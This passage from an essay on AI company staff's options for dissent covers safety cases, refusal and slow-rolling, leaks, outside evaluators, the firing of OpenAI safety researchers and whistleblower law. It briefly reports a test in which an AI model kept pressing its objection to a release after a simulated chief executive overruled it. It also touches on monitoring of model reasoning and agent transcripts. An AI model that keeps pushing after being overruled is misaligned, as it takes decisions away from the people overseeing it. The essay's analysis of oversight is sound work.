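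The halting power mainly concerns training. Before using a model internally or giving it access to more systems, the project's technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board, and a supermajority would have to approve it. On a nine-member board with a two-thirds rule, four doubters could stop the project from proceeding. Because the teams would have to show that the system is safe, a tester who objected wouldn't have to prove it unsafe, as Boisjoly felt he did. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models before training them, and infers that pauses would probably be necessary.

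AI companies offer their staff less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible breach of the framework or a concern about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports, and to take corrective action when it confirms a problem. This process suits a tester who finds that a colleague skipped a required evaluation much better than one who agrees that everyone followed the rules but thinks the advisory group misjudged the evidence. The framework gives the second tester no independent panel, deadline or right of appeal. That tester can write a memo, as US officials did about Grok, but nobody has promised to answer it.

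OpenAI has moved some way toward the proposal on halting dangerous work. It explained in August that since the summer of 2026 it has monitored models for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. The system's most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. But an automated alert triggers this duty, and OpenAI's description doesn't extend it to an employee's own suspicion.

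Companies also disclose little about how their internal channels work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers describe how staff can report incidents and how the company reviews its internal use of models. Publishing the number of reports and their outcomes would help staff judge whether reporting is worthwhile, although zero reports might mean either that nothing was wrong or that staff were afraid to report problems.

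Outside reviewers can supply some of the missing independence. In November, OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that cover disputes and discussions with employees (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Five weeks earlier, it had fired Tomek Korbak, who understood the reason to be his communication with METR. Employees may therefore wonder what they can safely tell the assessors.

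Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management, but warn that staff may also censor themselves. They set out several ways a company could respond if reviewers found that it had broken its own framework, ranging from delaying certain work until it complied in every area to delaying nothing. If the company chose to delay nothing, a tester could convince the reviewers of a breach and still see the model released on schedule.

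## Refusing the work, alone or together

A tester who has objected in writing and been overruled can still decline to do the next piece of work. She might refuse to run the last tests a release needs, adapt a model for a particular customer, or sign a finding she doesn't accept. She can refuse openly, or she can slow-roll by agreeing to do the work and deliberately delivering it late.

### Open refusal and slow-rolling

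Open refusal and slow-rolling can delay a release by the same two weeks. After an open refusal, though, the leader knows why the work has stopped and can give it to somebody else, narrow the deployment, discipline the tester or reconsider. A leader who hears only that the tests are "taking longer than expected" will probably conclude that the task is hard, and may drop another test to save time. The slow-rolling tester has taken over a decision that belongs to the leader, who can't contest it without knowing there is a dispute. Milburn condemns slow-rolling for this reason, although many officers in the war college survey would consider it.

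Slow-rolling does extra damage in safety work, where honest delays are common. An executive who discovers that one tester invented a need for more trials has reason to suspect another trick when a different tester finds something odd in the results and asks for two more weeks.

In 2026, after OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon, *OpenAI employees, now is the time to stop doing good work* urged staff who objected to stay in their jobs and stop doing them well, instead of quitting. Readers replied that staying dishonestly needs a much stronger justification than leaving does, and that society would work badly if people sabotaged every employer they thought unethical. Defenders answered that an engineer who never shared the company's aims owes it little loyalty, and that by staying she might learn something worth disclosing or gain some influence. But the objection to slow-rolling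 doesn't depend on loyalty, because the engineer is taking a salary for work she is only pretending to do.

Delay has sometimes prevented harm, which is the best argument on the other side. In September 1970 President Nixon ordered air strikes on Palestinian guerrillas in Jordan who were holding the passengers of hijacked airliners. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird later said he had thought the strikes unwise and had blamed bad weather until the moment passed. The hijackers eventually released the hostages. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and power stations as the Allies advanced. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and many local officials obstructed the order, and much of what German civilians needed after the war survived. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Resisting Authoritarianism* counts "deliberate inefficiency by enforcement agents" among the established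 tactics of pro-democracy movements.

The German case is easier to defend because Hitler had no legitimate authority for the deception to violate. Nixon did, so Laird's case is a counterexample to the rule if the strikes would have killed hostages. But it was unusual, because Nixon gave the order during a crisis and a two-day delay was enough to end the matter. A company usually plans a model release over months, so two weeks of invented testing won't stop it unless somebody uses the time to change the executives' minds. The record is probably biased too, since officials are more likely to talk about stalling a disastrous order than a sensible one.

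Staff can often gain time honestly. A tester can ask for the instruction in writing, request a legal review, or insist on every step the company's own procedure requires. These moves may cause as long a delay as covert stalling, but the leader can see and overrule them.

### Evidence from failing democracies

Little research measures whether refusing works. The most relevant study concerns democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders dismantle the checks on their own power. A government depends on the cooperation of institutions that scholars call its pillars of support. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025), which draws on the same research, lists the main pillars as business, religious organisations, civic groups and the security forces.

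Pinckney and Trilling (2025), in *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, took a random sample of backsliding periods and recorded the actions of resistance campaigns and of people inside four pillars of support. They report that quiet diplomacy and relationship building by activists worked best at shifting a pillar's loyalty, and that noncooperation by insiders was particularly successful. According to figures that circulated among AI safety researchers in September 2026, noncooperation succeeded 67 percent of the time and verbal protest 33 percent. Protest of some kind made up 57 percent of the 293 tactics in the data, so insiders most often chose the approach with the worst record. When campaigners relied mainly on quiet outreach, the pillar moved towards democracy about 39 percent of the time. When they relied on pressure, it did so less often than when there was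 no campaign.

The sample of noncooperation tactics is small. If 57 percent of the 293 tactics were protests, about 126 were something else, and only some of those were noncooperation. If there were 30, the margin of error would put the 67 percent figure anywhere from about 50 to 84 percent. The true uncertainty would be larger because tactics used in the same country at the same time aren't independent tests.

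The figures are also correlations. If officials mostly refuse orders when the government is already in trouble, refusal will have a high success rate even if it contributes nothing. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) explains that people decide whether to defect partly by guessing what others will do, and that support can fall quickly once a government looks weak. Writers on civil resistance also often count stalling as noncooperation alongside open refusal, so the 67 percent is no evidence that an official who refuses openly does better than one who stalls.

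It is doubtful whether any of this applies to an AI company. One objection is that engineers could speak out and leave much more easily than dissidents, who face violence and prison. But the study covers elected governments, where insiders mostly risked their careers, their friendships and the contempt of their own side. AI staff risk similar things, plus valuable shares in the company.

Other differences matter more. A judge or police chief who refuses an order holds a legal power that the government may be unable to replace quickly, while an engineer has only skills. Most of the insiders in the study were resisting leaders who exceeded their authority, whereas an executive who approves a risky model usually has the authority to do so. A rival may also take a customer that the company turns away. Withholding work probably still hinders a leader more than criticism does, but nobody should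 expect a tester's refusal to succeed two times in three.

### Refusing and waiting to be fired

In September 2026, around the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*), a forum for AI safety researchers debated a proposal that staff who object to their company's work should instead stay, refuse the specific tasks they think wrong, and dare the company to fire them.

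Supporters of refusal argued that firing someone who refused would embarrass the company more than a resignation would. Executives who present themselves as thoughtful would have to explain to the remaining staff why they had fired a respected colleague for a moral objection, so they would probably negotiate. Someone who quits also leaves a vacancy that a less scrupulous person may fill. And refusing hurts a person's career more than quitting does, because other laboratories will hesitate to hire someone who might stop work, which makes the objection more believable.

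Critics replied that the company wouldn't fire anyone for refusing. It could move the refuser to a harmless post, wait for an unrelated mistake and dismiss her for that. Someone who resigns chooses when to leave and how to explain it. Outsiders can easily confirm that she has left, but they have no simple way to confirm that an employee who stays has stopped doing harmful work. Others pointed out that most tasks in a laboratory aren't plainly good or bad, and that members of a safety team are rarely asked to do anything the press could easily present as wrong.

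Agencies also sideline people. For *The Loyalty Trap*, Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan held 127 interviews with current and former US federal employees during the first Trump administration. Hamilton College reports that they heard of appointees sidelining experts under threat of political retribution.

The critics seem right that sidelining a refuser is the company's easiest response, and it defeats a plan that depends on a public dismissal. Refusing still ends her own contribution to the work she objects to. She can also make it harder for the company to fire her on a pretext by naming the task and her reason in writing at the start. For example, she could write "I won't prepare this model for this customer" while remaining willing to do everything else. If she refuses all work until the company changes direction, the company can truthfully say that it fired her for not working. One researcher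 who joined OpenAI already determined to avoid harmful projects reported that this had been possible, but credited an easygoing manager and an established reputation, neither of which a new recruit can count on.

### When refusal changes a decision

A refusal changes the leader's decision only if working around the refuser would be worse for the leader than giving in. At Thiokol, the managers easily worked around Allan McDonald's refusal to sign, because a vice president signed instead.

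Suppose dropping a contract would cost a company 500 and each day of delay costs 10. If one engineer refuses to work on it and a colleague takes over within two days, the refusal costs the company 20 and the contract goes ahead. If 20 engineers refuse together and the company needs 60 days to replace them, the delay costs 600, so dropping the contract is cheaper. If the same 20 refused one at a time, and each was replaced within two days, the delays would cost only 400 and the company would keep the contract. Refusing together is more effective because the colleagues who could have taken over are refusing too.

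The first people to refuse bear the risk without knowing whether others will follow. Waging Nonviolence gives an encouraging example from the law. After Perkins Coie refused to give in to pressure from the Trump administration, Jenner & Block and WilmerHale also went to court. Staff can reduce the risk by pledging to refuse only if, say, 15 colleagues make the same pledge. A company that hears of the pledge early can still reassign the people most likely to join.

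A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?* thought AI was more than 50 percent likely to kill everyone, but still advised concerned staff to stay because their replacements would be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger. The commenter thought staff should wait until many of them could press for a pause together, since a strike now would only get them fired. This argument is reasonable if that day is coming and staff will still be hard to replace when it does.

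### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the US military analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against it, and around a dozen resigned. Separately, nine respected cloud engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts, according to press accounts, and Google postponed the feature. That June the company decided not to renew its Maven contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

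The protest worked by most measures. Google had roughly 85,000 employees, so nearly 5 percent had signed, and the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at the start. Executives were weighing a small contract against employees whom rivals would gladly hire. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the objections contributed to the decision, and that Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work.

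So the staff changed what Google did but didn't stop the military from getting the technology. The gains inside Google didn't last. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

### The EPA declaration

In late June 2025, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "Declaration of Dissent" accusing the agency's leaders of undermining its mission. Newsday reported more than 170 signers soon afterwards, and Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) gives nearly 300. Some signed anonymously, and none had refused any work.

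On 3 July the EPA put about 140 signers on leave, according to a letter from US senators released by Senator Murray's office (2026). In early September it suspended about 100 of them for two weeks without pay, the workers' union told Bloomberg Government (*EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent*, 2025). The senators say the agency fired 20 people in all, while Government Executive reported around 15. Six of those fired appealed in December to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes.

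The EPA defended the firings by saying it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for officials who use their position to "undermine, sabotage, and undercut the will of the American public," as quoted in *EPA staffers challenge their terminations over dissent letter* (Frazin, 2025). It also said that the declaration contained inaccurate information meant to mislead the public. An elected administration is entitled to have its policies carried out, and officials who attack those policies under their job titles could make it seem that the agency opposes them. But the signers had said they were writing in a personal capacity, and the agency's own ethics staff had concluded that they were within their rights, according to *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’* (Bogardus, 2026). Calling an open letter sabotage also treats open dissent as covert.

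The consequences of signing depend heavily on who runs the agency. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group that helps represent the fired EPA workers, compared how other agencies responded to similar letters. Most signers at the National Institutes of Health, and all of those at NASA and the National Science Foundation, faced no discipline. The federal disaster agency put more than a dozen on paid leave for eight months and then reinstated them. Potential signers couldn't have predicted how their agency would respond. The EPA declaration didn't change the policy. Later in July the agency announced that it would close its research office, which the signers had opposed dismantling.

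### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its two limits, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They warned that the government was trying to split the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports more than 450 early signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signers stayed anonymous, but the organisers, who worked for neither company, had verified that every signer was a current employee.

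The total grew to nearly 900, according to Nolan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would set the same limits as Anthropic, but OpenAI still made its own agreement with the Pentagon. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, later filed the brief that Judge Lin cited when she ruled for Anthropic. The brief seems to have had more effect on the court than the letter had on their employers.

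The signers were right about the problem. After Maven, the military found other suppliers, so staff who want to deny it a use of AI have to get several companies to refuse. But the signers asked their leaders to refuse and didn't threaten to stop work themselves. There were also few of them. Alphabet, Google's parent, now has roughly 190,000 employees, so even if every signer had worked there, they would have made up less than half a percent of its staff. An executive could sign the agreement and expect to lose hardly anyone, and Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation was the exception.

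A protester who acts almost alone has even less bargaining power. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes looking for the most effective way to pressure Google over its sales of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, after federal agents killed at least two people in January. The writer admits to defying the company without winning.

### Whether AI makes staff easier to replace

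AI agents are increasingly another source of replacement labour for AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed about how much of their research AI agents now do. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. It led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

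How that ratio affects a refusal depends on whether colleagues can take over the refuser's agents. If each member of a team of ten directs agents that do 5.7 days of work a day, and a day of agent work is worth as much as a day of human work (a generous assumption), the team produces 10 + 57 = 67 days of work each day.

| Team members who refuse | Work lost without agents | Work lost if the others take over the agents |
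|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 13% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

One person can't really supervise 57 days of agent work a day, so the loss from nine refusals would be much higher than 13 percent. The first few rows are more realistic, and in those an individual's leverage already seems to have fallen a good deal. If everyone refused, the work would still stop, but only for as long as the agents need somebody to direct them.

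For now, AI work often still has to wait for people. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. When people are the slowest part of the process, a refusal by the few who set the direction or approve the results could hold up more work than it did before. Pistillo and colleagues note that people still make the consequential decisions on whether to go ahead. They add that this is unlikely to last, because each remaining human step becomes more tempting to automate. The companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

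Testers may lose their leverage before the people who approve releases do. Agents already generate test data and summarise evaluation results, so a company whose testers refused to work could still run many of the tests. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week, and staff read about 50 of them. Once tests can run without testers, their refusal to sign off on a model would matter mainly where the rules require a human signature. Staff who want a lasting say have reason to bargain for such rules while the company still needs their work, since a later strike may have less effect.

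The AI replacements may not be entirely compliant either. *‘This is AI out of control’* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reports that in a test Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude objected to the release of a model and kept pursuing the matter after a simulated chief executive had overruled it. Anthropic treats such behaviour as a fault to correct, and a company can train its AI agents, unlike its staff, to stop objecting.

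## Taking a concern to overseers, evaluators or the press

A tester who refuses to work on a release can't stop it if a colleague or an AI agent does the work instead. But she may know something that outsiders don't, such as the result of a failed test, and she can tell them. The law entitles legislatures, regulators and inspectors general to the information. An outside evaluator such as METR may receive whatever its contract with the company allows. A reporter has no right to the information, although US newspapers can generally publish what people give them.

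Staff can raise a general concern with the press without leaking confidential documents. According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), US lawmakers called for new rules in September after an Anthropic researcher went public with concerns about AI escaping human control. Reporting that a particular model failed a particular test is harder, because the proof belongs to the employer.

### Answering a legislature

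Officers may tell Congress things their civilian superiors would rather keep from it, because Congress shares control of the military. The usual example is General Shinseki's estimate of the troops needed to occupy Iraq. At a Senate hearing in February 2003, he first said he would leave specific numbers to the commander in the region. He gave his figure of several hundred thousand only when Senator Carl Levin asked for a range. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told a House committee that such estimates were "wildly off the mark."

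Shinseki served out his four-year term and retired that June, although the Pentagon is often said to have fired him for his estimate. Newspapers had named his likely successor the previous spring. The public rebuke was still a warning to other officers. In 2006 General John Abizaid, then commander of US forces in the region, told senators that Shinseki had been right. Congress had received the estimate more than three weeks before the invasion but had not used it to change the plan.

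Lieutenant Colonel Alexander Vindman handled Ukraine at the National Security Council, the White House's foreign policy staff. He listened to the July 2019 call in which President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, and took his concerns to the council's lawyers. When the House of Representatives opened an impeachment inquiry, the White House told officials not to cooperate, but the House subpoenaed Vindman and he testified. In February 2020, two days after the Senate acquitted Trump, the White House removed Vindman from his post. He retired from the Army that summer, and his lawyer blamed a campaign of bullying by the president.

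Vindman described what he had heard on the call, which few other people could do. He also complained that outsiders were promoting a view of Ukraine that conflicted with the consensus among government agencies. Critics replied that the president sets foreign policy and isn't bound by that consensus. An AI tester could expect a similar reply if she told a committee the system's failure rate and then added that the agency head should never have wanted the system.

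Legislative testimony is widely accepted, largely regardless of whether the witness is right, because the legislature has its own authority over the matter. The witness is therefore informing one principal about another's conduct. The witness also speaks under oath and by name, and the executive can hear the evidence and answer it, as Wolfowitz did. Top officers have promised to give committees their honest opinion, so a president who appoints them knows this may happen.

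A company researcher makes no such promise, but Congress can subpoena her too, and a confidentiality agreement with her employer is not a good reason to ignore a subpoena. Volunteering the same information is riskier, because she then depends on whistleblower law for protection. Outside evaluators can also inform legislators. The chief executive of Apollo Research, which OpenAI has brought in as an evaluator, has spoken to the US Senate about AI systems that don't act as their developers intend.

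### Leaking to the press

In August 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, warned the Pentagon in a confidential assessment that without more troops the war effort "will likely result in failure." On 21 September, while President Obama was still deciding how to respond, Bob Woodward published the assessment in the Washington Post. Nobody has publicly established who gave it to him. In December Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops, fewer than the roughly 40,000 McChrystal had wanted, and set a date to start withdrawing them.

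McChrystal's warning was within his expertise, and he had sent it to the right people. The leak put Obama in a harder position, because rejecting a general's advice does a president more political damage once the public has read it. Obama couldn't question the leaker or find out why the document had appeared that week. Congress could have heard the same advice lawfully. Senator John McCain wanted McChrystal to testify that autumn, but most senators preferred to wait until Obama had decided, and McChrystal appeared before them in December.

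Leaks are still common, and governments seldom prosecute the people responsible. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), a Harvard Law Review article, the legal scholar David Pozen counted roughly a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in US history, although presidents constantly denounce leaks. He argued that prosecutions are rare partly because the executive branch benefits from lax enforcement, and not only because leakers are hard to catch, which is the usual explanation.

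Officials often want to put out information without taking responsibility for it, for example to test reactions to a policy. Pozen calls such an authorised disclosure a "plant," and a disclosure whose authorisation is unclear a "pleak." If the government punished every real leak, reporters would know that any unpunished anonymous disclosure was official. Tolerating some real leaks keeps the planted ones believable. It also reassures Congress and the public that they will learn of some things the executive would rather hide, which makes them more willing to accept a great deal of secrecy.

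Pozen's theory gives a junior tester little reason to expect tolerance for a leak. Senior officials, who have the best access to reporters and are hard to tell apart from authorised sources, benefit most from that tolerance. Agencies can also punish leakers informally, by cutting off their access or shutting them out of meetings. AI companies may have similar reasons to tolerate executives who talk to reporters, but they can dismiss a tester without proving a crime in court.

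### When leaking may be justified

The case for leaking is strongest when the lawful recipients can't or won't use the information. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, copied a secret history of the Vietnam War that showed officials had misled the public for years. He first offered it to members of Congress, including Senator William Fulbright. Congress oversaw the war and was entitled to the history, so a lawful route existed, but the legislators who had the document would not risk releasing it. In 1971 Ellsberg gave most of it to the New York Times.

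Overseers can also be uninformed. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI has repeatedly disclosed incidents late. According to this account, the company reported the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They also say it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it, and would not tell members of Congress who asked about others. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked." The three writers help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, but if they are right, regulators and legislators could not have asked about some incidents because they did not know about them.

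Staff may also turn to reporters because the company has stopped listening. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives lose enthusiasm for a safety team and its funding shrinks. Some of its members then speak out, and the company breaks up the team while announcing that safety is now everyone's responsibility. This helps explain why people leak, but a public complaint doesn't do much for safety if the company then dissolves the team.

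These arguments support going outside the company more strongly than they support giving a newspaper everything. A leaker usually doesn't know what other staff or officials know, and can't control what happens to a document after releasing it. Ellsberg kept the volumes on diplomatic negotiations from the press because publishing them might have damaged peace talks. The Washington Post left out parts of McChrystal's assessment after Pentagon officials said they could endanger operations. An AI tester would have to take the same care with instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, because the people she was trying to protect the public from could use them once they were published.

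A leak can also damage the work of people with the same concerns. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported on a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised fears about whether people could still monitor the model's reasoning. Researchers check the reasoning that many AI models write before they answer, because it sometimes reveals that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Three OpenAI researchers who later lost their jobs there, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, were trying to persuade rival companies to limit designs that make this monitoring harder. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking the story and say the article undermined their work. They don't explain how, but a company may find it harder to accept a limit when the public already knows that a rival has gained from ignoring it.

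Leaks also tend to make companies more secretive. Executives who fear another leak may share safety results with fewer people, which makes it harder for staff to find problems. A tester who finds a fault, for example, may not have access to the data that would confirm it.

### OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers

The three OpenAI researchers had been talking to outsiders as part of their jobs. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the case. Jasmine Wang helped run the programme that produced safety cases. METR published a detailed report on the attack in late August.

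On 12 September Altman said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access." On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House agreement under which AI companies would work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures."

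A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's advisory and oversight groups, including its board-level Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI replied on X on 9 October that it had acted after "a thorough investigation," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons or connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

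The researchers' accounts differ. The last column gives the question a written rule would have had to settle in each case.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports receiving | The researcher's defence | What a rule should have settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing the policies for the investigation | What the contact may send an evaluator without asking first |
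| Balesni | "Speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | Board members and senior executives knew of his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | Who approves material for outsiders, and where they record the approval |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | Whether staff who promptly report accidental access have committed an offence |

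Korbak says the company gave him its reason only verbally, when the head of safety told him that they no longer trusted him. A guard took his badge and walked him out. The letter also mentions a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared. The researchers say that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

Korbak and OpenAI may disagree less than it seems. Both accounts would be accurate if OpenAI had a written policy that Korbak breached, but his managers had for months accepted the same conduct from him and others. The two sides do conflict directly over METR, because he says it was the reason and the company has declined to link the two. A written statement of reasons, given to each of them on the day, would have shown which side is right.

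The claims about OpenAI's motive are harder to test. Chan reported that the researchers blame the company's corporate interests and that the company denies this. The reason Wang received did not involve outside organisations, which weakens the theory that OpenAI was punishing contact with them. But the company dismissed all three people together and describes their quite different acts as a single pattern, which makes a common motive easier to suspect. If OpenAI thinks the evidence is too sensitive to publish, it could show it to an independent reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusion.

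Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. Before METR arrived, OpenAI could have named the staff who might talk to it and listed the material they must never send, such as model weights. It could also have appointed someone to answer doubtful cases within a day, and promised a warning before dismissal for an honest mistake. The written record would then have shown whether Korbak's messages were allowed. It would not have shown why managers enforced the rules, but a specific rule that staff have followed is much harder to use as a pretext.

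OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very advanced AI, said the company had fired him for leaking after he shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers for comment. Mowshowitz discussed this account at the time in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said such sharing was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed sensitive material, much as Balesni said two years later. This is only one side of the case, but OpenAI had at least two years' notice that its staff and managers disagreed about what staff could show outsiders.

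### The terms for outside evaluators

OpenAI's agreements with the four evaluators in November answer some of these questions. Evaluators want access to staff because they can't find everything by testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final tests before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and reacts to warnings. Employees know the weak points, and a tester whose managers have ignored a finding would know which records the evaluator should request.

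Under the terms Apollo has disclosed, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo's staff. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff have to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This protects an approved employee from Korbak's problem, since her authority to talk is on record. But an unapproved tester who fears her manager is worse off, because Apollo would have to tell OpenAI about her.

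Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. The company has a legitimate interest in controlling these conversations, because an evaluator may also work for several of its rivals and an engineer who talks freely could reveal a training method worth billions.

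Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what the employee had said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential.

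OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, offers a better route for serious warnings. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. A tester's finding could therefore reach the board even if the public never saw it. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

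Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but judged that it fell short of what Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. By early December, Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the scope of Apollo's four-month project, which might prevent it from reaching a firm conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The evaluators can't order a change to a release and can only inform the company, its board and, within limits, the public.

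### The 2024 dispute over silence

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from disclosing that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety, refused to sign. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the agreements not to criticise it.

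A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to tolerate open criticism, not to enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after every other route has failed. They wanted staff to be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process existed.

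*The Open Letter*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, complained that the signers had written about legal documents instead of warning the public about the dangers. The criticism has some force, because the signers' letter contained little new information about any AI system. But employees who expect to lose most of their savings for speaking won't say much about dangers until someone removes that threat. The letter's main subject was also the one that legislators could most easily act on.

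### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws mostly forbid employers to retaliate against certain people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients. Staff are protected only if they meet every condition. The table compares the main laws that could apply to AI, along with a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who it protects | What the report must be about | Who may receive it |
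|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of leading AI developers who work on the most serious safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, including a legislature |
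| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors | A breach of the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | A supervisor, a federal regulator or Congress |
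| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Most civilian federal employees | A breach of law, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger | Anyone, unless a statute or secrecy classification forbids it |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law written for staff at the leading AI developers. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. All three researchers OpenAI fired would probably have qualified, but a product engineer who came across the same evidence would not.

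The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular type, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of this kind.

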